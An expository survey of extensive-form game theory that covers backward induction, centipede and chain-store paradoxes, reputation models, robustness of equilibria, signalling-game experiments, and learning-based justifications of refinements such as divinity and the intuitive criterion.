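Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, replaces knowledge with belief and shows that rationality can't be common belief throughout every play of a game. In the centipede game, if the players still shared a belief in rationality at move 2, Bob would have to think that Ann had continued even though she expected him to stop, accepting 1 when she could have had 2. A rational player wouldn't do that, so the shared belief can hold at the start but must fail at some point if Ann continues. Reny argues that players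 who foresee this can rationally depart from subgame-perfect play from the beginning.

Beliefs allow this because, unlike knowledge, they can be wrong. Elchanan Ben-Porath worked out which outcomes are possible if players are initially certain of each other's rationality, certain that the others are certain, and so on. For almost all payoffs in perfect-information games, these are the outcomes that remain after one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies and then deleting strictly dominated ones until none are left.

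In the four-move game, the first round removes only Bob's plan to continue at both of his moves. Ann's plan to continue twice is then strictly worse than stopping at move 1 with probability 1/4 and at move 3 with probability 3/4, so it is removed next. No other plans are removed, so Ann may still stop at move 1 or 3, and Bob at move 2 or 4.

To see why this is consistent, suppose Bob is certain Ann will stop at move 1. If she continues, he no longer has to believe that she is rational, so he may expect her to continue again and therefore continue himself. If Ann anticipates this, she continues at move 1 and stops at move 3 with a payoff of 4. Both players are rational throughout, and Bob's only error is his initial belief about Ann.

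Aumann and the critics are therefore answering different questions. Aumann's theorem concerns players whose knowledge can't turn out to be false, so Bob never has to revise it. Binmore and Reny ask what Bob would do if he discovered that he was wrong. Binmore (2011) later argued in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* that Aumann's claim can be justified if we reinterpret knowledge suitably. But a player who is only very confident that the others are rational may discover that she was mistaken. For such players, the first two premises don't imply backward induction, even in the centipede game.

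Hillas and Kohlberg defend a weaker version of backward induction, which treats it as a series of tests. To check whether a rational player would avoid a move, as a proposed equilibrium requires, we suppose that she makes it and look for a self-enforcing way to play from there. If every such way would make the move worthwhile, a rational player might well make it, and we must reject the equilibrium. If some such way would make her regret the move, the equilibrium passes the test, and we needn't insist on what the players would do after the move.

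In the centipede game, Bob stops at move 2 in every equilibrium of the game that starts there. Ann would therefore regret continuing, so the test supports stopping at once. The defence depends on the assumption that players abandon their belief in rationality only when the evidence against it is compelling. A single decision to continue may not be compelling, but ten fights in the chain-store game are stronger evidence.

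### Optimality only where a player's own strategy can lead

Reny's response was to weaken sequential rationality. If a player's strategy is to stop, what would she do if she had continued? The others may have no good reason to think she would act optimally, because they would be observing someone who had just abandoned her strategy. Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, therefore requires optimal play only at information sets that a player's own strategy doesn't rule out:

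$$u_i(h\mid\sigma,\mu)\ge u_i\big(h\mid(\tau_i,\sigma_{-i}),\mu\big)\quad\text{for every }\tau_i\text{ and every }h\text{ that }\sigma_i\text{ can reach.}$$

Here "can reach" means that some behaviour by the other players would lead to $h$. Cao and Dang (2025) explain in *A Characterization of Reny's Weakly Sequentially Rational Equilibrium* that the concept keeps Kreps and Wilson's consistent beliefs. It is the same as the weakly sequential equilibrium that Govindan and Wilson used to define forward induction.

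This requirement still removes the empty threat in the first version of the entry game. The incumbent moves only once, so its own strategy cannot prevent play from reaching its information set, and it must accommodate there.

Weak sequential rationality makes a difference when the same player moves twice. In Dilmé's game from the discussion of trembles, each player gets 2 if player 1 stops and 1 if player 2 stops. If both continue, player 1 chooses whether each gets 3 or 0. Under backward induction, both continue. Weak sequential rationality also allows player 1 to stop while planning to choose 0 if both continue. Her own decision to stop prevents her from reaching that last choice, so her plan for it needn't be optimal. Player 2 expects 0 from continuing, so he would stop, and player 1 does better to stop first.

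In the centipede game, weak sequential rationality changes the plans but not the outcome. Ann might stop at move 1 while planning to continue at move 3 with probability 1/3. Bob is then indifferent at move 2 and may continue with a probability of up to 1/3. Ann still stops at move 1, because continuing is no better for her than stopping when Bob's probability of continuing is that low.

Another way to drop the fourth premise is to treat earlier moves as evidence about a player's whole plan. In *Historical Equilibrium*, a concept in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026), payoffs are still evaluated from the end of the game backwards, but players do not optimize afresh at each node as if the moves that led there carried no information.

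### Strong belief in rationality

Reny's concept allows a player to stop expecting rational play from someone who has surprised her. In the opposite approach, she strongly believes that others will play rationally. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) describes a strong belief as one that a player maintains unless it is inconsistent with what she has seen.

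David Pearce introduced the corresponding solution concept, extensive-form rationalizability, in 1984. According to *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023), Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi showed in 2002 that it follows from common strong belief in rationality, and that each round of the procedure corresponds to one more level of such belief. The procedure starts with all strategies and repeats two steps:

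1. At each information set, a player must be certain that the others are using strategies that have survived as many rounds as possible, given that play has reached that set.
2. A strategy survives the round only if some beliefs of this kind make it optimal at every information set that the strategy itself doesn't rule out.

In Dilmé's game, the first round deletes player 1's plan to continue and then choose 0. If player 2 gets to move, he must then believe that player 1 will choose 3, so he continues. Player 1 expects this and also continues. Strong belief in rationality therefore restores the backward-induction outcome, which weak sequential rationality did not guarantee.

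Hillas and Kohlberg's version swaps the 2 and the 3, so that player 1 gets 3 by stopping and at most 2 by continuing. No rational plan includes continuing, so if player 1 does continue, player 2 can't go on believing that she is rational and may expect anything. What player 2 would expect doesn't affect the outcome, because player 1 stops whatever she expects player 2 to do.

In the four-move centipede game, the procedure takes four rounds. The first removes Bob's plan to continue at move 4. In the second, Ann is certain that Bob would stop there, so she would stop at move 3. In the third, if Bob is surprised to reach move 2, he must assume that Ann has the most sophisticated plan that allows it, which is to continue at move 1 and stop at move 3, so he stops at move 2. In the fourth, Ann stops at move 1.

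Bob explains Ann's earlier move by assuming that she was rational but wrongly expected him to continue. The move then gives him no reason to expect an irrational one later. In perfect-information games without ties, extensive-form rationalizability always gives the backward-induction outcome, though players' plans off the path can differ from those of backward induction.

However, strong belief is an assumption about how people revise their beliefs. Bob could also have explained Ann's move by supposing that she planned to continue twice, hoping he would continue at move 4. That plan is rational for someone who doesn't think Bob is rational. Under the procedure, he chooses the explanation that attributes more sophistication to Ann, but his own rationality doesn't require this.

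Strong belief in rationality alone also doesn't settle the second version of the entry game. If the two types can expect different replies, entering can be rational for only the weak type, so the incumbent may still fight.

### A reputation game with two towns

After ten fights, the eleventh firm in the chain-store game might also suspect that the store is rational but enjoys fighting, or has costs that make a price war profitable. Kreps and Wilson (1982) added this possibility to Selten's game in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explored similar ideas in a companion article, using models with more institutional detail.

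Suppose the store has branches in only two towns and is tough with probability 0.1. A tough store always fights because it prefers to. An ordinary store has Selten's payoffs. The store knows which kind it is, but the entrants don't.

In the second town, an ordinary store accommodates entry. If the second entrant thinks the store is tough with probability p, it expects a payoff of 2(1 − p) from entering and 1 from staying out, so it enters if p is below 1/2.

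In the first town, an ordinary store that accommodates an entrant reveals that it is ordinary. It gets 2 in each town, or 4 in total. If it fights, it gets 0 in the first town and then either 5 or 2 in the second. It can't always do the same thing in equilibrium:

- If an ordinary store never fought, the second entrant would take a fight as proof that the store was tough and would stay out. Fighting would then yield 5, more than 4.
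- If an ordinary store always fought, a fight would reveal nothing. The second entrant would still think that the store was tough with probability 0.1, so it would enter, and fighting would yield only 2.

The ordinary store must therefore randomize. If it fights with probability f, the second entrant is indifferent after a fight when

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9f}=\frac12,\qquad\text{so } f=\frac19 .$$

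The second entrant stays out after a fight with probability 2/3. Fighting then gives the ordinary store an expected payoff of 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 2 = 4, the same as it gets from accommodating. A 10% chance of a tough store is therefore enough to make fighting rational for an ordinary one, which would never fight if everyone knew its payoffs.

The first entrant faces a fight with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, so entering is worth 1.6 and it enters. If the store were tough with probability 0.3, an ordinary store would fight with probability 3/7. The total probability of a fight would be 0.6, so entering would be worth only 0.8 and the first entrant would stay out. If there were only one town, the same entrant would get 1.4 by entering.

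With n towns left, a firm stays out if it thinks the store is tough with probability above (1/2)ⁿ, so each additional town halves the probability needed to deter entry. In Selten's game with 20 towns and a 10% chance of a tough store, the first 17 firms therefore stay out. An ordinary store would certainly fight any of the first 16 that entered, because accommodating even once would ruin its reputation.

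The calculation depends on what firms believe after an unexpected accommodation. Kreps and Wilson assume that firms take it as proof that the store is ordinary. They note that some other beliefs would also work, but that firms must become considerably less worried that the store is tough, or the store would have no reason to fight. The result also depends on which kind of unusual store the modeler considers possible. If the unusual store always accommodated instead, an ordinary store would gain nothing by imitating it, and every firm would enter.

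Kreps and Wilson keep every player sequentially rational and answer the chain-store paradox by changing the game, so that a past fight is evidence about future ones. Rosenthal had suggested a similar explanation, but preferred to model players' doubts about what others will do, rather than doubts about others' payoffs.

### How payoff doubts can rescue an empty threat

When players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, the modeler can justify many equilibria that the refinements reject. In the entry game with a known strong entrant, suppose that with small probability ε the entrant is instead a reckless firm, which enters however it expects the incumbent to respond. The incumbent would get 2 by fighting the reckless firm, as with the weak entrant in the second version.

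Suppose the strong firm stays out and the incumbent fights. Only the reckless firm enters, so after an entry the incumbent gets 2 by fighting and 1 by accommodating. The strong firm would get −1 by entering. Everyone strictly prefers their plan, even if ε is one in a million, so the threat to fight, which was empty before, is now credible.

Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine showed in 1988 how general this is. As Hillas and Kohlberg summarize their results, it matters whose payoffs a surprising move can call into question:

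- If a deviation can reveal unusual payoffs only for the player who deviated, every normal-form perfect equilibrium can be self-enforcing. These are the equilibria that survive some small trembles over complete plans.
- If it can also reveal unusual payoffs for other players, every Nash equilibrium can be.

The reckless firm is an example of the second case, because the incumbent learns from its entry that fighting gives a higher payoff than accommodating. If the reckless firm differed only in its own payoffs, the incumbent would still get −1 by fighting, so it would accommodate. Dilmé's game is an example of the first case. A small chance that player 1 wants to continue and then choose 0 has the same effect as the trembles over whole plans, so an ordinary player 1 again stops at once.

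Such doubts also weaken forward induction. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, notes that if every plan could be optimal under some possible payoffs, no move is evidence of irrationality. Strong belief in rationality then places no useful limits on what players believe after a surprise. It still limits those beliefs somewhat when the modeler can rule out some of those payoffs. Wang proves that its predictions then also hold despite small errors in how the model describes players' initial beliefs about payoffs and about each other's beliefs.

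### Robust behaviour and robust outcomes

Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine study whether an equilibrium can survive some suitably chosen doubt about payoffs. Takahashi and Tercieux (2020), in *Robust Equilibrium Outcomes in Sequential Games under Almost Common Certainty of Payoffs*, ask whether it survives every small doubt. The modeler may add any unusual types, as long as the probability that all players have their normal payoffs is close to 1. An equilibrium is robust if every such game has a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in which the normal types behave nearly as they do in the original equilibrium.

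The empty threat fails this test, although it survives another kind of doubt. If the entrant may be the reckless firm, which differs only in its own payoffs, the incumbent sees entry with positive probability, however rare that firm is. The incumbent then does better by accommodating, so the strong firm enters as well.

But the test can also reject a game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium. In Takahashi and Tercieux's example, player 1 can stop or continue, and player 2 responds to continuing by punishing or yielding. The table lists player 1's payoffs first.

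| Player 1's type | Stop | Continue, player 2 punishes | Continue, player 2 yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Unusual, probability ε | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 4, 2 |

Without the unusual type, player 2 would punish and player 1 would stop. This behaviour is no longer an equilibrium when player 1 might be the unusual type, which always continues. If the normal type always stopped, player 2 would infer that any player 1 who continued was the unusual type, and would yield. The normal type would then gain by continuing.

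In the equilibrium close to the original outcome, the normal type continues with probability ε/(1 − ε). The two types are equally likely after player 1 continues, so player 2 gets 1 on average from either response. Player 2 punishes half the time, so a normal player 1 gets 2 on average from continuing, the same as from stopping. If ε is 0.01, player 1 continues with a total probability of only 0.02, which falls to zero as ε does. The outcome is therefore robust, although player 2's behaviour never approaches certain punishment. The same holds for a range of nearby payoffs, so the example doesn't depend on an exact tie.

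Takahashi and Tercieux prove that for almost all payoffs, a game has at least one robust outcome, even if it has no robust behaviour. The difference arises because an off-path reply has no effect on the outcome in the original game, but a rare unusual type can completely change which reply is best. The outcome can survive if the normal types respond with small changes, as player 1 does here.

Every robust outcome is stable in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense and results from some proper equilibrium, but an outcome can have both properties without being robust. In perfect-information games, for almost all payoffs, the backward-induction outcome is the only robust one. This gives a reason to expect that outcome without assuming that players would follow their backward-induction plans after an unexpected move.

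In the second version of the entry game, the outcome in which both types enter is robust, but the one in which both stay out is not. Reckless firms that are equally likely to be strong or weak undermine the outcome in which both stay out, just as equally frequent mistakes did in the test for stability.

These results are compatible with the reputation model, where a small doubt overturned backward induction, because the limits are taken in a different order. Takahashi and Tercieux fix the game and then make the doubt as small as necessary, while in reputation models the doubt is fixed and the game is then made longer. In the 20-town game, the first firm stays out if the chance of a tough store is above about one in a million. If the chance is one in a billion, the first firm enters and the store accommodates it more than 99.9% of the time. For a real chain store with many branches, a doubt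 of more than one in a million is easy to imagine, so the reputation model is probably the better guide.

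## What people do in experiments and where learning leads

Since the 1980s, economists have studied how people respond to surprising moves by paying volunteers to play short games repeatedly with changing partners. Experimenters can see directly whether anyone carries out an empty threat. They learn less about belief restrictions, because they usually observe choices but not the beliefs behind them.

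### Eight signalling games

For *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (1990), Banks, Camerer and Porter ran 13 sessions with students at three American universities and staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In each period, a computer divided six people into three random, anonymous pairs. In each pair, the sender had one of two equally likely types and chose one of three messages. The receiver saw the message and chose one of three replies. Most groups played each game for ten periods. Each payoff point was worth 25 cents, and people earned about $20 in a two-hour session.

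Two of the games had only one Nash outcome, and pairs reached it about four times in five by the later periods. Each of the other six had two pooling equilibria, one of which passed a test that the other failed. The table shows how often pairs reached each equilibrium in periods 6 to 10. Each row covers 60 to 150 plays.

| Test that separates the two equilibria | Equilibrium that passes | Equilibrium that fails | Neither |
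|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive criterion | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| Divinity | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universal divinity | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| Never a weak best response | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Stability | 56% | 6% | 38% |

The fifth test is slightly stricter than universal divinity. It excludes a type if some other type would strictly gain from the unsent message whenever the first type would be indifferent.

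The game in the first row works much like the first version of the entry game. One of its equilibria depends on the receiver answering a certain message with a reply that gives both players 0, although the other replies would give the receiver 1 or 2. In periods 6 to 10, senders chose this message 47 times, and no receiver gave the damaging reply. The 22% in the table came from senders who avoided the message anyway. When the game ran for 20 periods, the sequential outcome made up 97% of play in the last ten. This is good evidence for sequential rationality at a final move, because receivers did not carry out the empty threat and most senders expected this or learned it.

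The game in the second row tests a restriction on beliefs. Neither equilibrium involves its third message. The payoffs from the other two messages are as follows, with the sender's payoff listed first.

| Sender | Message 1: A | Message 1: B | Message 1: C | Message 2: A | Message 2: B | Message 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Type 2 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 6 |

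In one equilibrium, both types choose message 2 and the receiver replies with C. The receiver would answer message 1 with A, which is optimal only if the probability that type 1 sent it is at least 2/3. But type 1 gets 3 in this equilibrium and could get at most 2 from message 1, so the intuitive criterion rules it out. In the other equilibrium, both types choose message 1 and the receiver replies with B. Pairs reached this equilibrium far more often, and when the game ran for 20 periods, they reached it in every one of the last ten.

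Even so, the senders did not pool as the theory predicts. In periods 6 to 10, 90% of type 2 senders chose message 1, but only half of type 1 senders did. In several games, each type tended to choose the message whose equilibrium was better for that type. Receivers rarely chose a bad reply, so most departures from equilibrium came from the senders.

Exactly one of the two equilibria in every row of the table is stable, and its share of play varies from 20% to 73%. Both equilibria in the divinity row pass the intuitive criterion, yet together they account for only 53% of play. The table therefore doesn't establish that people follow the refinements as far as divinity and no further. Banks and colleagues also tried to explain the choices with simpler rules, such as treating all replies as equally likely or choosing the message with the best worst case. No single rule explained them, but when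 all the rules led to the same message, senders chose it more than 80% of the time.

### How early play can teach the wrong lesson

Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt tested games like beer-quiche in 1992. In their basic game, subjects usually reached the equilibrium that the intuitive criterion selects, but in another treatment the early rounds led them to the one it rejects. In *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games* (1993), they changed the payoffs without changing the set of equilibria. Subjects reached the more refined equilibrium more often with some payoffs, and the less refined one more often with others. This happened both when the intuitive criterion separated the equilibria and when only one of them was sequential.

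A change to the beer-quiche game shows how this can happen. The receiver gets a third reply, which is never optimal because the receiver always loses 1 by using it. This reply gives the sender 6 after the breakfast he likes less and 0 after the one he prefers. An inexperienced sender who treats the three replies as equally likely expects (3 + 1 + 0)/3 = 4/3 from his preferred breakfast and (2 + 0 + 6)/3 = 8/3 from the other. Surly senders therefore start with quiche and wimps with beer.

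Receivers learn from this to duel after beer and not after quiche. Wimps then switch from beer to quiche, which gives them 3 instead of 0. Surly senders stay with quiche because it gives them 2, while beer would give them only 1. Everyone ends up having quiche. The intuitive criterion still rejects this equilibrium because it ignores replies that are never optimal, but the receivers' belief that beer drinkers are wimps comes from experience.

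*Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* fits a learning model to how people play these games. Brandts and Holt's account of how beliefs form predicts the direction in which people switch strategies, but not the speed. The more general experience-weighted attraction model, in which past payoffs make a strategy more or less attractive, predicts the speed better.

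The intuitive criterion also predicts poorly in some markets where separation is wasteful. In *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets*, firms know more than investors about their own value and can burn money as a signal. The criterion often failed to predict behaviour when another sequential equilibrium would have made everyone better off. The outcome seemed to depend on how much a valuable firm could earn by deviating and successfully revealing its type. This fits Schmidt and Buell's later results, which favour undefeated equilibrium.

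### Reputation in a lending game

*Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) tested whether people build reputations as Kreps and Wilson's theory predicts. In each of eight periods, a lender decides whether to lend, and a borrower who gets a loan repays or reneges. Most borrowers earn more by reneging, but there is a small, known probability that the borrower earns more by repaying. In the sequential equilibrium, ordinary borrowers repay early to protect their reputations, then renege more often as the end approaches.

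After many repetitions, people played roughly as predicted, but borrowers repaid more often and for longer. Camerer and Weigelt could explain the difference if lenders added a "homemade" probability of 0.17 that a borrower would prefer to repay. In the chain-store game with 20 towns, adding 0.17 to the probability of a tough store raises it from 0.10 to 0.27, and the first 19 entrants stay out instead of the first 17.

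A homemade probability estimated from the results can fit many patterns, so a harder test is whether the theory predicts what happens when the payoffs change. In *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, Neral and Ochs (1992) used the same payoffs as Camerer and Weigelt and got similar results. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically, but in the opposite direction to what the theory predicted. Homemade probabilities could not account for this, and the one that fitted Neral and Ochs's data differed from Camerer and Weigelt's.

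The theory's predictions about payoff changes can be counterintuitive because players randomize to keep each other indifferent. In the game with two towns, suppose the store's payoff from keeping an entrant out rises from 5 to 8. An ordinary store should still fight in the first town with probability 1/9, since that probability depends only on the entrants' payoffs. But after a fight, the second entrant should now stay out with probability 1/3 instead of 2/3, even though the store has more to gain from scaring it away. The lending experiments therefore give much stronger support to the idea that people protect their reputations than to the exact equilibrium.

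### Two models of imperfect players

Agent quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1998, relaxes the assumption that players always choose the best action. At each information set, a player chooses better actions more often, but makes mistakes. In the usual version, the probability of action $a$ is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u(b)}},$$

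where $u(a)$ is its expected payoff and a higher λ means fewer mistakes. Players know that others make mistakes too, and their beliefs are correct. Every action has positive probability, so Bayes' rule always applies.

In the second version of the entry game, suppose the incumbent accommodates with probability r. Entering is worth 2r − 1 to a strong firm and 3r − 2 to a weak one. Whenever r is below 1, entering is worth less to the weak firm, so weak firms enter less often than strong ones. The incumbent therefore believes an entrant is weak with probability below 1/2, and prefers to accommodate. As λ grows, the incumbent almost always accommodates and both types enter.

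As with proper equilibrium, the result depends on the units of the payoffs. If we divide all the weak firm's payoffs by four, weak firms can enter by mistake more often than strong ones, and the threat can survive. In a laboratory the problem is smaller because both types' payoffs are sums of money. McKelvey and Palfrey found that the equilibria their model selects matched patterns in the data from Banks and colleagues and from Brandts and Holt, even where the intuitive criterion gives a different answer.

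Cursed sequential equilibrium, from Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2025), in *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, keeps the assumption that players choose their best action but relaxes the one that they fully understand how others' actions depend on private information. A player with cursedness χ, a number between 0 and 1, puts weight χ on the mistaken idea that all types behave in the same average way. The player's belief about a type after seeing an action is then

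$$\text{new belief}=\chi\times\text{old belief}+(1-\chi)\times\text{belief from Bayes' rule}.$$

This limits beliefs even after a surprise. In the second version of the entry game, the incumbent must still believe that an entrant is strong with probability at least χ/2. The incumbent is willing to carry out the threat only if this probability is at most 1/3, so the threat remains possible only if χ is at most 2/3. If 99% of entrants were weak, cursedness would not remove the threat for any value of χ.

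Cursedness rules out the beer and quiche equilibria at the same threshold. Both require the receiver to duel after the unexpected breakfast, which the receiver will do only if they believe the sender is surly with probability at most 1/2. A cursed receiver puts that probability at 0.9χ or higher, so both equilibria disappear when χ exceeds 5/9. Above that level, the receiver never duels, so each type chooses its favourite breakfast.

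In one of Brandts and Holt's games, the less refined equilibrium even survives at higher levels of cursedness than the more refined one. The sender has two equally likely types and chooses between messages I and S. Pooling on I passes the intuitive criterion and pooling on S fails it. With the receiver's payoffs that Fong and colleagues report, pooling on I requires the receiver to assign type 1 a probability of at most 2/7 after an unexpected S, and pooling on S requires at most 1/3 after an unexpected I. Since cursedness keeps this probability from falling below χ/2, pooling on I survives up to χ = 4/7 and pooling on S up to χ = 2/3. Fong and colleagues consider such changes in the set of equilibria consistent with what Brandts and Holt observed.

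*Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), by Cohen and Li, has a similar name but relaxes a different assumption. Its players neglect how others' unobserved actions depend on earlier events in the game, but reason better once they have seen those actions. The model applies to all finite game trees with perfect recall.

### What players never find out

In these models, people's beliefs about others' strategies are assumed to match actual play at least roughly. Players who learn only from their own experience may never correct a belief about a move that nobody tries. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's plan is a best reply to beliefs that are correct about what the player observes but may be wrong about everything else.

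In the first version of the entry game, suppose every incumbent would accommodate, but every potential entrant believes that incumbents would fight. Nobody enters, so nobody discovers the mistake. These strategies aren't even a Nash equilibrium, because an entrant that knew the incumbents' plan would enter.

Different types can also end up with different beliefs. Suppose incumbents always fight, but every new entrant expects accommodation with probability 0.6. Entering then seems worth 0.2 to a strong firm and −0.2 to a weak one. Strong firms enter, get into fights and eventually give up, while weak firms stay out and go on believing that incumbents usually accommodate.

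### Young senders who experiment

Patient players have a reason to test such beliefs. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2017) studies a large population in which senders and receivers meet at random in each period. Newcomers replace those who die. Each sender keeps the same type for life and sees only how receivers respond to the signals she sends. Receivers learn the sender's type at the end of each meeting.

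An unfamiliar signal may have a low expected payoff now but still be worth trying, because a sender who finds that it works can use it for the rest of her life. For example, suppose a new entrant thinks there is a 10% chance that all incumbents accommodate and a 90% chance that they all fight, so that one attempt settles the matter. If it values each period's payoff at β times that of the period before, entering once is worth

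$$0.1\times\frac{1}{1-\beta}-0.9L,$$

where L, the loss from a fight, is 1 for a strong firm and 2 for a weak one. With β = 0.92 this is 0.35 for a strong firm and −0.55 for a weak one, so only strong firms experiment. With β = 0.99 both types try once.

Fudenberg and He generalize this comparison. A signal is more compatible with type θ′ than with θ″ if it is strictly the best signal for θ′ whenever it is at least tied for best for θ″. They prove that θ′ then sends the signal at least as often over its lifetime as θ″ does, whatever receivers do. The proof uses the Gittins index, the highest average payoff a sender can expect from trying a signal and stopping at the best time. The index includes both the immediate payoff and the value of what the sender may learn.

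Senders experiment in only a tiny fraction of the periods in a long life, but receivers can still learn from these experiments. Suppose players live for about 1,000 periods, and each strong firm enters 20 times before giving up. An incumbent with the same lifespan meets about 500 strong firms and sees about 10 of them enter. As players become more patient, senders experiment more, and eventually most receivers' experience outweighs their initial beliefs.

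So suppose a signal is more compatible with θ′ than with θ″, and some reply to it would give θ′ more than its equilibrium payoff. Receivers who see the signal must then end up with beliefs that do not raise the probability of θ″ relative to that of θ′. Banks and Sobel's divinity imposes the same restriction, but here it results from how often each type experiments with the signal. The second version of the entry game meets both conditions, with the strong firm as θ′, so the incumbent accommodates and the threat fails. The quiche equilibrium also fails, because surly senders try beer at least as often as wimps do.

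In the example with β = 0.99, patient experimentation doesn't justify D1's more extreme belief, because both types try entering equally often and the incumbent has no reason to rule out the weak type. If 99% of entrants were weak, the threat could therefore survive, as it does under divinity.

Learning supports sequential rationality in signalling games because senders try every promising signal, so receivers have to respond to each one. But in longer games, a player may have little reason to experiment at a decision that rarely arises. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine showed in 2006 that even patient learning need not lead to backward induction in games where everyone sees all earlier moves.

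The laboratory results don't test this theory directly. In Banks and colleagues' sessions, each participant played most games for only ten periods and was the sender in about half of those periods, so senders had little time to benefit from experimenting with different messages.

### Knowing the other side's payoffs

In this model, senders don't know the receivers' payoffs, so they may try a signal in the hope of a reply that no sensible receiver would give. Fudenberg and He (2017), in *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*, show that this can reverse which types experiment more. In one of their games, a sender who enters can get a third reply that is never optimal for the receiver, and weak types like it more than strong types do. If senders don't know the receivers' payoffs, weak types may enter more often than strong types, hoping for this reply, so the equilibrium in which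 both types stay out can pass the test. If senders know the payoffs, they don't expect the third reply, strong types experiment more, and only the equilibrium with entry remains.

A reply that was never optimal had the same effect in the modified beer-quiche game. But Brandts and Holt found that payoff changes could alter behaviour even when the equilibria stayed the same. Laboratory subjects can usually see the payoff tables, so they can work out what a receiver should never do, but apparently they may not use that knowledge from the first round.

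When players do know each other's payoffs, Fudenberg and He show that every outcome of patient learning must satisfy one condition, and that a stricter condition, together with some requirements that preferences be strict, is enough for patient learning to reach an outcome. Every divine equilibrium satisfies the first condition, and every equilibrium that satisfies it passes the intuitive criterion. Every equilibrium that satisfies the stricter condition has the same outcome as a universally divine one. Learning therefore supports restrictions about as strong as divinity. In the second version of the entry game, the equilibrium in which both types enter satisfies the stricter condition, so patient learning can lead to it.

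Knowing payoffs can also leave beliefs less restricted, because informed senders never try a signal that no type could gain from under any sensible reply, so receivers keep whatever beliefs they started with. *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (2017) extends the compatibility idea beyond signalling games by requiring that more compatible players tremble more often. In signalling games, player-compatible equilibria also satisfy Fudenberg and He's original restriction.

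### Speeches that senders actually make

Cho and Kreps defended the intuitive criterion by imagining a speech from the sender to the receiver. In *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, Clark and Fudenberg make such speeches part of the game by letting senders attach to any signal a message that doesn't directly affect payoffs. For example, a firm can enter and announce that it is strong. Receivers are initially trusting, roughly meaning that they believe a claim until they have seen it prove false. Senders also live much longer than receivers, so most of the senders a receiver meets already know how receivers respond.

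Play can't settle at an outcome where both types of entrant almost always stay out. If it did, experienced strong firms must have found that entry is unprofitable even when they announce their strength. Entering with that claim would also be unprofitable for weak firms, which need a higher chance of accommodation, so experienced weak firms wouldn't make it. Most incumbents would never see a false claim, so they would still trust claims of strength and accommodate firms that enter and make them. But strong firms would then gain by entering, so they wouldn't keep staying out.

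This argument doesn't depend on how many potential entrants are weak. If 99% were weak, then in the remaining equilibrium every strong firm and about 2% of weak firms would enter, and the incumbent would accommodate with probability 2/3. Two thirds of the firms that enter would be weak, which leaves the incumbent indifferent. Weak firms would get 0 from entering and strong firms 1/3. This equilibrium includes the weak firms that follow the strong ones, so the Stiglitz critique doesn't apply to it either.

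A type is justified for a signal if some mixture of sensible replies would make that type willing to send the signal without giving any other type a strict gain. Clark and Fudenberg require that at least one message sent with each signal lead to a reply that is optimal against justified types. In the earlier hiring game, whenever a low-quality firm is willing to hire, a better firm strictly gains, so the low type is not justified. The equilibrium without hiring therefore fails this test, although it passes D1.

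The reverse can also happen. In a second hiring game, a high-quality firm loses 5 instead of 2 from low effort, and no belief makes both high and low effort optimal for the worker. D1 uses only replies that a single worker could give, and under those replies a medium-quality firm gains whenever a low-quality one is willing to hire. But different workers can have different beliefs. If 22% of them choose high effort and the rest choose low effort, the low-quality firm expects 0.22 × 4 − 0.78 × 1 = 0.10 from hiring, while both better types expect a loss. This makes the low type justified, and the equilibrium without hiring survives.

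In a class of games where the types' preferences are similar enough, Clark and Fudenberg's concept and D1 essentially coincide. Learning therefore provides a basis for using D1 to select the least-cost separating equilibrium. The assumption about lifetimes suits a company that hires many workers over the years better than a small firm considering entry into one market. For the small firm, neither learning model gives a strong reason to expect the incumbent to interpret entry correctly.

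### Noise and the cost of looking

Another approach makes observation noisy so that no signal has probability zero. According to Jeitschko and Normann, a main result of this literature, which Steven Matthews and Leonard Mirman obtained in 1983, is that noise often leaves a single separating equilibrium where the game without noise has many.

Noise can select an equilibrium in the beer-quiche game. Suppose the receiver mistakes one breakfast for the other 1% of the time. If all senders had quiche, a receiver who thought she saw beer would attribute it to an error and still believe the sender was surly with probability 0.9. She wouldn't duel, so surly senders would switch to beer. If all senders had beer, she would ignore an apparent quiche for the same reason, and wimps would switch to quiche.

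In the equilibrium with noise, surly senders have beer and about 8% of wimps have quiche. Someone who seems to have had quiche is equally likely to be surly or a wimp, and the receiver duels such a person about half the time. As errors become rarer, fewer wimps have quiche, and the outcome approaches the beer equilibrium. Adding noise therefore leads to the same equilibrium in this game as the intuitive criterion, without requiring the receiver to interpret an unexplained deviation.

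In the entry game, the result depends on the prior probabilities. If both types of firm sometimes enter by accident, equally often, and neither enters on purpose, then an entry doesn't change the incumbent's beliefs. The incumbent accommodates if half of potential entrants are weak, but fights if 99% are. This noise removes the same threats as divinity and leaves the one that only D1 removes. If weak firms entered by accident more often, the threat to fight could survive even with equal numbers of both types, so the modeler still has to justify the assumed accident rates.

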